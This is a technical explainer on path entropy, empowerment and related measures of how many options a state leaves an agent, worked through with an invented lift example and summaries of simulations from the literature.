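# Path entropy, empowerment and average optimal value as measures of keeping options open

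## Agents, future paths and bits

Keeping one's options open means staying in positions from which one can still do many different things. Since the early 2000s, researchers in physics, artificial life and machine learning have proposed ways to measure how many options a situation leaves an agent. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a bacterium, a robot or a chess program.

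Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew as an everyday example of keeping options open. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and they decide this without imagining every future in which they might use it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, similarly treat money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social rank and the sugar around a bacterium as sources of options. They also point to the board game Othello, where a player's mobility (the number of distinct moves available) is a strong guide to how well that player is doing.

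Mobility is about the simplest possible measure, but it has two faults. It counts two moves separately even if they lead to the same result, and it counts moves whose results the mover does not determine. A boat without a rudder might drift into any of twenty harbours. A boat with a rudder but little fuel can reach only two, though its skipper chooses which. In *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, Kiefer (2025) distinguishes the variety of outcomes, which is greater for the first boat, from their controllability, which is greater for the second. Much of the disagreement between measures of options is about how much of each to require.

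### A lift with a worn button

The standard model for such questions is the Markov decision process, which can be illustrated with an invented lift. The building has a lobby, a first floor, a second floor and a basement. In the lobby, a passenger can press 1 or 2. Button 1 always works, but half the time button 2 takes the lift to the first floor instead of the second. On both upper floors, the passenger can press L for the lobby or B for the basement, and these buttons always work. Once the lift reaches the basement, it jams permanently.

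A state is the situation the agent is in, here the floor. An action is what the agent does, here pressing a button. The transition probability p(s'|s,a) is the chance that doing a in state s leads to state s', so p(second|lobby, 2) = 1/2. It depends only on the present state and action, not on how the passenger got there, which is what "Markov" means. A modeller can still account for the past by including it in the state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of eating an apple after finishing the coffee. A state can capture that goal only if it records whether the coffee was finished first.

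A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. "Press 2 in the lobby and L upstairs" is a policy. A path, or trajectory, is a sequence of successive states, with the actions where these matter. Once the policy is fixed, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under the example policy, a passenger who starts in the lobby and makes three moves goes up, comes down and goes up again. Each trip up can end on the first or second floor, so there are four such paths, each with probability 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4.

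The basement is an absorbing state: once in it, the agent never leaves. Definitions differ slightly in which actions remain available there. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls a state terminal when every action leads straight back to it, so the agent may still have several actions to choose from. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) allows only one action there, "stay". The difference doesn't affect a measure that depends only on which states follow, but a measure that also credits variety in the actions would score a jammed lift with ten dead buttons higher than a jammed lift with one. When paths are considered over a fixed number of steps, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues pad a path that ends early by repeating the absorbing state, so that all paths have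 the same length.

A reward function represents what the passenger wants by assigning a number to each state (or to each state and action). Suppose the passenger likes the café on the second floor and gets a reward of 1 for each time step spent there and 0 elsewhere. The return of a path is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the path lobby, second, lobby, second has a return of 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629.

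The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, and the optimal value is the expected return under the best policy. For the café, the best policy is to keep pressing 2 in the lobby and L upstairs. Over an unlimited future, the lobby's value V satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.9V), so V is about 2.37. The basement's value is 0. If the reward of 1 is in the basement instead, the basement is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the lobby is worth 8.1, because the basement is two moves away. The value of a position depends on the goal, which makes it hard to score positions before the goal is known.

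### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory offers a way to score variety without mentioning goals. The entropy of a random outcome X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x),

which Salge and colleagues describe as the uncertainty about X before anyone observes it, or equally as the average surprise on observing it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the case of ten equally likely outcomes, at about 3.32 bits. In general n equally likely outcomes give log2 n bits, and unequal odds give less. Some authors, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues among them, use natural logarithms, which multiplies every entropy by about 0.69 and leaves every ranking alone.

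Now let the passenger in the lobby choose a button by tossing a fair coin. Write A for the button and S' for the floor where the lift stops. The lift reaches the second floor only if the passenger presses 2 and the button works, so with probability 1/4. Hence

H(S') = −(3/4) log2(3/4) − (1/4) log2(1/4)

= 0.311 + 0.500 = 0.811 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(S'|A), is the uncertainty that remains on average once the action is known. After button 1 there is none. After button 2 there is a full bit, since the lift is as likely to stop at one floor as at the other. So

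H(S'|A) = (1/2) × 0 + (1/2) × 1

= 0.5 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(A;S') = H(S') − H(S'|A)

= 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

The information that the action carries about the next state equals the total uncertainty about the next state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The first term measures variety, and the second measures noise, which is variation in what the lift does that the passenger doesn't control. The difference is the variety that comes from the choice of button.

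The quantity is symmetric, so one can also calculate it from how well someone who sees where the lift stops could guess which button was pressed. Before the lift stops, the guesser has 1 bit of uncertainty. If it stops at the second floor (probability 1/4), the passenger certainly pressed 2. If it stops at the first (probability 3/4), the odds are two to one in favour of button 1, which leaves 0.918 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.689 bits, and 1 − 0.689 is again 0.311.

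Because mutual information is symmetric, it doesn't show the direction of causation. Two quantities can carry information about each other because the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. If passengers pressed 2 mostly on days when a technician had just repaired it, records of past journeys would make the button look better than it is. Salge and colleagues therefore define the relation between actions and outcomes by intervention, using what would happen if the agent were made to take each action. Transition probabilities in a decision process already have this meaning, so within the model the mutual information can be read as the influence of actions on outcomes.

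### Channel capacity

The figure of 0.311 bits depends on the coin toss. A passenger who always presses 1 conveys nothing by pressing it, and the mutual information is zero, although the lift is exactly the same lift. To describe the position instead of the passenger's habits, one takes the best case. The transition probabilities from a given state form a channel, with the action as input and the next state as output, and the channel capacity is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

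C = max over p(a) of I(A;S').

For the lift, let q be the probability of pressing 2, and let h(x) be the entropy of an outcome with two possibilities, of probability x and 1 − x. The lift reaches the second floor with probability q/2, and each press of 2 leaves one bit of uncertainty about where the lift ends up, so I = h(q/2) − q. Setting the derivative to zero shows that I is largest at q = 2/5, which gives a capacity of log2(5/4), or about 0.322 bits.

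| Probability of pressing 2 | Entropy of the next floor | Entropy left once the button is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.722 | 0.400 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The bottom row is like the rudderless boat. A passenger who always presses the worn button gets the greatest possible variety of floors but has no control over which one. The entropy of what happens next is therefore highest in this row, but the mutual information is zero, as it is in the top row, where nothing varies.

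Capacity can be a fraction of a bit because it is defined over many uses of the channel, as the highest rate at which information can get through reliably. In a thousand separate rides from the lobby, a passenger with a good enough code could send a watcher upstairs roughly 322 bits with very few errors. Repairing the button raises the capacity to 1 bit, the base-2 logarithm of the number of floors, two. Salge and colleagues show that without noise, capacity is always log2 of the number of distinguishable states that the available actions can reach. Capacity therefore also avoids mobility's double counting, because a second button for the same floor adds nothing.

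### Scoring a state and acting on the score

A measure of options gives each state a score, and an agent that maximises the measure moves towards states with high scores. Someone could accept the measure but reject the idea of maximising it.

The lift example shows this gap. Looking one step ahead, the lobby has a capacity of 0.322 bits, the basement has 0, and each upper floor has 1 bit, because L and B both work there and lead to different places. An agent that always moves to the highest-scoring state within reach will ride up, return to the lobby because it scores higher than the basement, and ride up again, forever. It never presses B. But if B were removed, the upper floors' score would fall to zero, since only one button would remain. So the agent seeks out the upper floors because of an option it will never use. In the lobby, it has no reason to press 2 exactly two times in five,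 because both buttons lead to floors with the same score.

Salge and colleagues make the general point that the distribution of actions that achieves the capacity is not the one an agent driven by the measure would follow. Klyubin and colleagues picture the calculation as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of the body that remains. They adopt the result as a utility to guide behaviour only afterwards. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise treat the maximising distribution as just "a device for scoring the state".

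The second step also requires choices. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) defines the score as an entropy over future paths, then uses a separate equation to turn it into a force that pushes a system towards higher scores. A free parameter sets the force's strength. Turner and colleagues first define the power of a state, then say that one action seeks more power than another when it leads, on average, to states with more power. An agent also needs scores for separate states before it can steer by them. If pressing "up" raised the lift on half of all days and lowered it on the other half, the capacity calculated over a mixture of days could be zero, while a passenger who knew which kind of day it was would have full control. The term "empowerment maximisation" is also used loosely. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* uses it for training a policy both to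 approach the capacity of its current state and to visit states where the capacity is high. The lift-riding agent above only seeks out high-capacity states.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues are the partial exception. They score a state by the variety of future paths that the agent's own policy will generate from it, so the score already depends on how the agent will behave.

Evidence that a score counts options correctly is not automatically evidence that an agent should maximise it, or vice versa. Salge and colleagues concede that a maximiser will not seek out a state that somebody wants it to reach if that state scores low. This counts against using the score as an instruction, but leaves open whether the score counts options correctly. Klyubin and colleagues and Wissner-Gross and Freer both test their measures on a cart with a pole hinged to it, and Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart swings the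 pole up and balances it without being instructed to. This result supports maximising the measure in that setting. It is weaker support for the measure as a definition of options, since an upright pole could also score highly on quite different measures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that an objective in actual use would sum scores over all the states a policy visits, which can reverse a comparison made at a single state.

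Most research has focused on three measures. Path entropy is the entropy of the distribution over future paths from a state. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's possible actions to the states or observations that follow. Average optimal value is the expected return of the best policy, averaged over many possible reward functions. The measures differ in whether randomness outside the agent's control counts as an option, how far ahead they measure, how finely they distinguish outcomes, whether the agent has to use its options for them to count, and whether an option that serves no goal has any value.

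## Measuring options by the entropy of future paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer build their measure from an idea in standard physics, the entropic force. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so random jostling tends to crumple them. Physicists call each exact arrangement a microstate, and each overall condition, such as the length of the band, a macrostate. The entropic force is

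F = T ∇S,

where T is the temperature, S is the entropy of the macrostate, and the gradient ∇S gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

Wissner-Gross and Freer replace arrangements with futures. In their version a microstate is a whole path that the system might follow over a fixed duration τ, and a macrostate is the set of all paths that begin from the same present state. Each present state X then has an entropy of its own, the causal path entropy:

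Sc(X, τ) = −kB ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

x(0) is the present state, x(t) is a path that starts there, and Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability of that path given x(0). The integral is over all possible paths. This is the ordinary entropy formula with natural logarithms and Boltzmann's constant kB, which converts the result into physical units. Air, heat and other surroundings can also affect the path, so the probability accounts for everything the environment might do over the same period.

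The force that pushes the system towards more varied futures is

F(X0, τ) = Tc ∇Sc(X, τ),

with the gradient taken at the present state X0. Tc, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force and is not a temperature that a thermometer could measure. Tc and τ are the only free parameters, and neither of them describes a goal.

The force disappears as τ approaches zero, because there are then no futures to compare. It also disappears in a space that is the same everywhere, because no position has more varied futures than any other. The same happens if the system and its environment are both deterministic, because each state then has exactly one future.

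### From random pushes to a steady force

Wissner-Gross and Freer rewrite the gradient in a form that is easier to picture. They assume a mechanical system inside a bounded region, in contact with a source of heat at temperature Tr. At short regular intervals, the heat gives each part that the force acts on a new random push, and these pushes average zero. The derivation has five steps:

1. The force on coordinate j equals Tc times the rate at which Sc changes when the starting position shifts slightly.
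2. Such a shift makes some paths likelier and others less likely, but the probabilities still sum to one. What remains is each path's change in probability, multiplied by −ln of that probability.
3. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its short steps. Only the first step begins at the starting position, so only that factor changes.
4. The landing point of the first step follows a bell curve. The effect of the shift on the probability of any landing point is proportional to fj(0), the random push that would take the system there.
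5. Putting these together gives Fj = −(2Tc/Tr) ∫ fj(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

The result is a weighted sum of the initial pushes along all the paths. Each path's push is weighted by −Pr ln Pr, the path's contribution to the total entropy.

A small invented example shows how this produces a direction. Suppose a particle near a wall is equally likely to get a push of −1, towards the wall, or +1, away from it. After a push towards the wall, the particle has two equally likely ways to continue, and after a push away it has eight. Each of the two paths that start towards the wall has probability 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 bit, for a total of 1 bit. Each of the other eight has probability 1/16 and contributes 1/16 × 4 = 1/4 bit, for a total of 2 bits. The sum of the pushes, weighted by these totals, is −1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = +1, which points away from the wall. If both pushes had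 eight continuations, the sum would be zero.

The path probabilities in this formula come from random jostling, so causal path entropy scores a state by where undirected noise could lead from there, regardless of any agent's plans. The formula also counts variety in every moving part of the system, including parts that the force doesn't act on. This matters in three of the four simulations.

### The four simulations

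The simplest system was a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushed it to the centre. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the centre is farthest from the walls, so random motion starting there can follow the most varied paths. Under ordinary diffusion, the particle's average position would also drift towards the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

In the cart-and-pole system, the force acted only on the cart. Once the cart had swung the pole up, the pole swayed slightly and irregularly, which reminded Wissner-Gross and Freer of how people sway when standing. Their explanation is that a pole at the top can reach any other angle using little energy. Spinning the pole would also produce many angles, but it would favour one direction of rotation and so reduce the variety of angular momenta.

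The tool puzzle imitates experiments with chimpanzees and crows. A large disc represents the animal, a small disc outside a narrow tube represents a possible tool, and another small disc is fixed inside the tube, out of the large disc's reach. The large disc struck the tool, which entered the tube and knocked the other disc loose. The large disc then bumped the freed disc about in what Wissner-Gross and Freer call "a sort of 'play'". Path entropy depends on the motion of all the discs, so freeing one that could not move before adds many possible paths.

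The cooperation puzzle has two discs in separate compartments, each with a handle at one end of a string. The string runs round a bar that holds a third disc out of reach. Pulling both ends at once brings the bar down much more forcefully than pulling one end or pulling at different times. Wissner-Gross and Freer started the two discs at unequal positions, so that bad timing would pull the string away from one of them. The discs first lined up and then pushed down on both handles together, which brought the third disc within reach. The explanation is again that having a disc they can hit makes more paths available.

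Wissner-Gross and Freer say the two puzzle results are, to their knowledge, the first time a simple physical process has completed standard tests of animal cognition. They suggest that adaptive behaviour in general might come from maximising the diversity of future paths. But the puzzles are easier for a disc than for a crow, because the force on the disc is calculated from the full dynamics of the system, while a crow has to find out how sticks and tubes behave. The two cooperating discs also have an advantage over two animals. If the general formula applies to each disc, both are pushed to increase the same entropy, that of the whole system, whereas two animals can have conflicting interests. A real agent would have to estimate the force, and Wissner-Gross and Freer propose that it could do this by sampling random futures from a learned model of its world.

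The simulations show that purposeful-looking behaviour can come from a formula with no target in it. This required a long enough horizon and a strong enough force, meaning that kBTc had to exceed the typical energy of the system, such as the energy needed to lift the pole.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues apply path entropy to agents that choose their actions. In their account, an agent aims to occupy as much of the space of possible actions and states as it can. Food matters because it supplies the energy to keep moving, whereas most theories of behaviour treat movement as a way to get rewards.

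A later statement of the view, *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026), arranges motives in levels. The top level is one permanent objective, to keep occupying paths. Temporary drives such as thirst sit below it, and goals such as walking to one of two wells sit below those. After an animal drinks, the goal and the thirst disappear, but the objective remains. Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that having a permanent objective stops a regress in which every goal needs a further goal to explain it. They also regard reward functions as arbitrary. For example, an engineer who builds a dishwashing robot must decide how much to weigh speed against broken glasses, noise and electricity, and these weights may be wrong if the robot moves to a canteen that has no glasses.

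Formally, an agent earns an intrinsic reward at each step that depends on how improbable the step was:

r = −α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s'|s,a).

π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's own policy gives to the action it took, and p(s'|s,a) is the transition probability. The return is again the discounted sum of the rewards along a path. An action that the agent was certain to take earns nothing, while a fair choice between two buttons earns 0.69α whichever one it presses. The average of −ln of a probability is an entropy, so the value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of

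α H(A|s) + β H(S'|s,a).

The weight α applies to action entropy, the variety in what the agent does. The weight β applies to state-transition entropy, the noise that remains once the action is known, as with the lift's worn button. Only the ratio β/α affects which policy is best. Moreno-Bote and colleagues instead use α for the weight on state-transition entropy.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show the effect of β with a simulated agent that shares an arena with a pet. The pet wanders at random, and the agent can use a lever to open or close a fence that restricts it. With β = 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, since using the lever was just another action it could vary. With α = β = 1, it left the fence open almost all the time, because a roaming pet adds transition entropy. They call this a basic form of altruism, but the same preference for transition entropy can lead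 an agent into a room where its actions have no predictable effect.

Causal entropic forces match this objective less closely than Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest. They treat these forces as a special case with a fixed horizon in which only the entropy of the final state counts, but Wissner-Gross and Freer define their entropy over whole paths. The 2013 measure also takes its path probabilities from undirected motion, while this objective takes them from the agent's own policy.

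### Why the measure is an entropy

There are other ways to reward variety, such as counting distinct paths. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive entropy from conditions on the "occupancy gain" C(p), which is how much an agent gains by making a transition of probability p. A transition here means an action together with the state that follows, so p is π(a|s) times p(s'|s,a). The conditions are:

- The gain depends only on the probability of the transition.
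- Rarer transitions gain more, because they take the agent into space that it would otherwise leave unoccupied.
- C is smooth, meaning that its slope changes continuously.
- Gains add up: the expected gain from a two-step path equals the expected gain from the first step plus the expected gain from the second.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues start their proof with a step that is certain. Two certain steps in a row make a certain path, so additivity requires C(1) = C(1) + C(1), and C(1) must be zero. They then consider a junction that the agent reaches with probability t and leaves by one of n equally likely exits. Each path through the junction has probability t/n, so additivity requires C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n). Probabilities multiply along a path while gains add, and the only smooth functions that turn multiplication into addition are multiples of the logarithm. Therefore C(p) = −k ln p, where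 k is positive because rarer transitions have larger gains. Averaging this gain over all transitions gives the entropy. The result also holds with discounting if the discount factor γ is interpreted as the probability that the path continues for another step.

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the first condition. Under this condition, two equally improbable steps count equally, even if one leads somewhere almost identical and the other somewhere completely different. It also makes no difference whether a step was improbable because the agent chose among many actions or because the world was noisy. Someone who thinks these differences should matter can accept additivity and still reject the conclusion.

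The proof also supports equal weights, since it concerns the combined probability of action and transition. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then generalise to other values of α and β. Most of their experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, which agrees with the theorem only where transitions are deterministic.

### The Bellman equation and dead ends

Because entropy adds up over time, the value of a state depends only on the entropy of the next step and the values of the states that could follow. This relation is the Bellman equation:

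V(s) = α H(A|s) + Σ π(a|s) [β H(S'|s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')].

The outer sum is over actions and the inner one over next states. The best policy gives each available action a probability proportional to

exp{[β H(S'|s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')] / α},

and the best value of s is α times the logarithm of the sum of these terms. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that these equations have exactly one solution, and that one can find it by starting from any guess and substituting repeatedly.

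In an absorbing state, where the agent can only stay, both entropies are zero at every later step, so the value is zero under every policy. This is the lowest value a state can have, because entropy is never negative. An agent that maximises this value tends to avoid death for the same reason it avoids a long corridor with no doors, although the formula has no term for survival.

The lift shows how strong this tendency is. Take α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9. The basement is worth zero, so the values of the lobby and of either upper floor satisfy

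V(lobby) = ln 2 + 0.9 V(upper)

V(upper) = ln(exp(0.9 V(lobby)) + 1).

The solution gives a value of about 3.80 for the lobby and 3.45 for an upper floor. In the lobby the agent presses both buttons equally often, but upstairs it presses L about 97% of the time. An agent that chose by coin toss everywhere would have more action entropy on each visit upstairs (0.69 instead of 0.14), but it would soon end up in the basement, and an upper floor would be worth only 1.69. The best policy accepts less action entropy now to get more later. With β = 1, the agent would press the worn button in the lobby twice as often as the good one because the worn button is noisy.

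The agent still presses B about 3% of the time. Moreno-Bote and colleagues write that the principle excludes transitions to terminal states, but the formula gives every available action a nonzero probability. With γ = 0.99, the probability of pressing B falls to about one in 10^15, so in a case like this an agent that looks far enough ahead is safe for practical purposes.

Experiments by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show the same trade-off in richer settings. In one, an agent moved through four rooms with food in a corner of each, lost energy at every step and could no longer act when its energy ran out. When its energy was low it went to the food with almost no variation, and otherwise it roamed through all four rooms. It ate more often when its energy store was smaller, as expected if food is only a means. A comparison agent rewarded for staying alive, and very slightly for eating, spent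 most of its time near a single food source. In another simulation, a mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to leave the food unguarded, going in each direction about equally often. A four-legged robot for which a fall was an absorbing state learned to steady itself, walk, jump and spin without any reward for doing so. A follow-up, *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, describes agents that play with objects or use them as tools to reach larger areas, much as the large disc did in the 2013 puzzle.

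Kiefer argues that this apparent survival instinct depends on a constraint hidden in how the modeller divides the world into actions and states. The lift supports the point. If the modeller counts ten dead buttons in the jammed lift as actions, the basement is worth ln 10/(1 − 0.9), or about 23, and under the same equations the agent presses B upstairs about 96% of the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find a related dependence when they measure action entropy relative to a uniform choice among the available actions. Every state then has the same best score, zero, so the agent acts at random everywhere and soon dies. The usual convention suits a dead animal or a robot with a flat battery, which has nothing left to do. But the principle leads an agent to avoid death only when combined with a suitable list of actions.

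### The strongest case for path entropy

The main attraction of path entropy is that someone who knows what can happen, and how likely it is, can score a state without specifying the agent's goals. Moreno-Bote and colleagues add that animals often behave as if variety mattered in itself. Rats prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food, and zebrafish keep moving even when every place is about equally rewarding. These findings are evidence against simple reward-seeking, but they are weaker evidence for path entropy in particular because other theories of curiosity also fit them.

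The mathematical case is that the entropy of a long path equals the entropy of its first part plus the average entropy of what follows, wherever one divides it. Mutual information between actions and states doesn't have this property. Suppose a passenger always presses 2 in the lobby, then presses L if the lift has reached the second floor and B if it has reached the first. At each step the current floor determines the button, so the mutual information between the button and the next floor is zero both times. Over the whole ride it is 1 bit, because the second button shows where the first trip ended. The path entropy of the ride is also 1 bit, but it equals the sum of the steps, with 1 bit from the first trip and none from the second.

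Moreno-Bote and colleagues regard additivity as a form of rationality because it treats every moment alike and lets an agent value an unlimited future without dividing it into episodes of arbitrary length. Additivity also makes the measure practical to compute. A planner can calculate each state's value from the values of neighbouring states instead of listing every path, the number of which grows exponentially with length. When there are too many states for this, existing reinforcement-learning methods can approximate the values. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained their four-legged robot with a standard algorithm that already included an action-entropy term, setting the external rewards to zero.

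## Measuring options by how far actions control future states

Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions can determine what it later perceives. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a guide to action that an animal could work out from its own surroundings and that would take the same form for every kind of body. Survival and reproduction provide feedback too rarely to guide an animal from hour to hour. Homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature and blood sugar within limits, provides more immediate guidance, but each species needs its own list of variables to regulate.

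Empowerment measures an agent's influence as the agent itself perceives it. An agent with a hundred actions has no control if it perceives the same result after all of them. If it can reliably bring about either of two results that it can tell apart, it has two futures to choose from. The principle, in summary, is "everything else being equal, keep your options open", so it applies when an agent has nothing more specific to do.

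Salge and colleagues later separated three hypotheses that motivate research on empowerment. The first is that animals without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment. The second is that evolution tends to produce more empowered organisms, and the third is that maximising empowerment helps artificial agents with a wide range of tasks. Salge and colleagues regard none of these as settled, but the definition of empowerment doesn't depend on any of them.

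### From a sequence of actions to a later reading

Suppose an agent in state s commits itself to n actions, carries them out without looking, and then reads its sensors once. Its n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the action sequence to that reading:

E_n(s) = max over p(a1, …, an) of I(A1, …, An; Sn | s).

Here Sn is the sensor reading after n steps, which is the state itself if the sensors capture the full state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over whole action sequences. Since the agent makes no observations between actions, the calculation can treat each sequence as a single large action.

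In the lift example, one-step empowerment from the lobby is the 0.322 bits calculated earlier, and two-step empowerment is 1 bit. Pressing 1 and then L returns the passenger to the lobby, pressing 1 and then B takes them to the basement, and they can't be on any other floor after two moves. The worn button makes no difference to the two-step value, because L and B work equally well from both upper floors.

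As the lobby example showed, the mutual information between an agent's actual actions and what follows depends on its habits as well as its position. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between this quantity and the capacity with a hiker on a mountain. At the summit, the hiker can take any of several trails down. The hiker keeps that choice by staying there and exercises it by walking down different trails on different days. The paper calls the capacity "potential empowerment" and the mutual information under a particular set of behaviours "effective empowerment".

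The choice between capacity and effective empowerment also affects what a maximising agent does. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) points out that capacity already assumes the best possible choice of actions, so an agent can raise it only by moving to a more empowered state. An agent scored on effective empowerment could also raise its score by staying put and varying its actions more. However, capacity includes options the agent may never learn to use.

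### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, empowerment is log2 of the number of reachable states that the agent can tell apart. The action sequence determines the outcome, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the outcome, which is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely.

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on an endless square grid that can step in four directions or stay where it is. There are 25 two-step sequences, but five of them end at the starting cell and several others share an endpoint, so the agent can reach only 13 cells. Its two-step empowerment is log2 13, or 3.70 bits. If it picked every action at random, the mutual information would be 3.54 bits, because it would end up at the starting cell too often. In general, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps.

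In five steps, the agent can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere on the empty grid. Klyubin and colleagues then add a box. If the box can't move, it blocks some routes, and empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits beside it. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because walks that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. This increase disappears if the agent's sensors don't register the box. The formula is the same in every case, with no term specifying whether the box is an obstacle or a tool.

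Klyubin and colleagues also compare empowerment with location in a maze of 100 cells. Ten-step empowerment ranges from 4.50 bits, or about 23 reachable cells, to 6.41 bits, or about 85. It tends to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covers only ten moves. They note that this relationship would not hold if the maze contained a predator. Every action has the same result for an agent that has been eaten, so its empowerment is zero, and cells near the predator would have lower empowerment even if they were central.

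### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When outcomes are noisy, counting them is not enough, and one has to find the best distribution over actions. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a guess and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes stand out most. For the two buttons in the lobby, it works as follows:

1. Start with any distribution that gives every action some probability, such as a coin toss between the buttons. The algorithm can never revive an action that starts at zero.
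2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall. Here the lift reaches the first floor with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4.
3. For each action, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s'|a) log2[p(s'|a)/p(s')], which measures how far the outcomes of that action differ from the overall mixture. Button 1 gives log2(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. Button 2 gives ½ log2(0.5/0.75) + ½ log2(0.5/0.25) = 0.208 bits.
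4. Average these values using the current action probabilities. The result, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information for the coin toss.
5. Multiply each action's probability by 2^d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The weights are 0.5 × 1.333 = 0.667 and 0.5 × 1.155 = 0.577, so the probability of pressing 2 falls to 0.577/1.244 = 0.464.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the mutual information hardly changes.

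| Round | Probability of pressing 2 | d for button 1 | d for button 2 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the limit, both buttons have the same d, so step 5 changes nothing. The capacity always lies between the average d and the largest d, so the gap between them is the most the calculation can be off by. After the first round, for example, the capacity is between 0.311 and 0.415 bits.

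The algorithm is difficult to use for long action sequences because it needs a probability for each one, and an agent with five actions has nearly ten million ten-step sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut called impoverished empowerment, which keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from their endpoints.

### Continuous actions and a limited budget

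An agent that could set a dial to any real number and read it back without error could convey an infinite amount of information with one setting. With continuous actions, capacity is finite only if the reading is noisy and there is a limit on how strongly the agent can act.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, make the problem manageable by assuming that the actions are weak. They first calculate the path that the system would follow if the agent did nothing. They then work out how much a small push at each moment would shift the later state, and put these sensitivities in a matrix. A standard decomposition of the matrix finds patterns of pushes that move the state in independent directions. Each direction becomes a separate channel with normally distributed (Gaussian) noise, and the capacity is

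C = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρi σi), where every σi ≥ 0 and Σ σi = P.

P is the agent's total control budget, σi is the part allocated to direction i, and ρi is the gain in that direction. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

Tiomkin and colleagues and Salge and colleagues both describe ρi as a singular value of the sensitivity matrix, the factor by which the matrix magnifies a push in the corresponding direction. But σi is a variance, so with noise of variance 1, ρi should be the square of that factor. An equivalent formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) confirms this, because the sensitivity matrix appears in it twice.

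The best way to divide the budget is called water-filling. Imagine a tank with an uneven floor, whose height in direction i is 1/ρi. Pouring in P units of water fills the deepest part first, and the depth of water over each part is the budget for that direction. Suppose the gains are 4 and 1, so the floor heights are 0.25 and 1. A budget of 0.5 goes entirely to the stronger direction and gives 0.79 bits. With a budget of 2, the water rises to 1.625, so the stronger direction gets 1.375 and the weaker one gets 0.625. Together they give 1.70 bits.

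The size of the budget can change which position scores higher. A position with two gains of 2.5 scores lower than the position above with a budget of 0.5 (0.70 bits), but higher with a budget of 2 (1.81 bits). Salge and colleagues found such a reversal with a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, empowerment was highest when the pendulum was upright, where small pushes have large effects. With a stronger motor, some settings made hanging straight down score well enough that the pendulum stayed there, because an agent that can force the pendulum anywhere has less need to start where small pushes have large effects.

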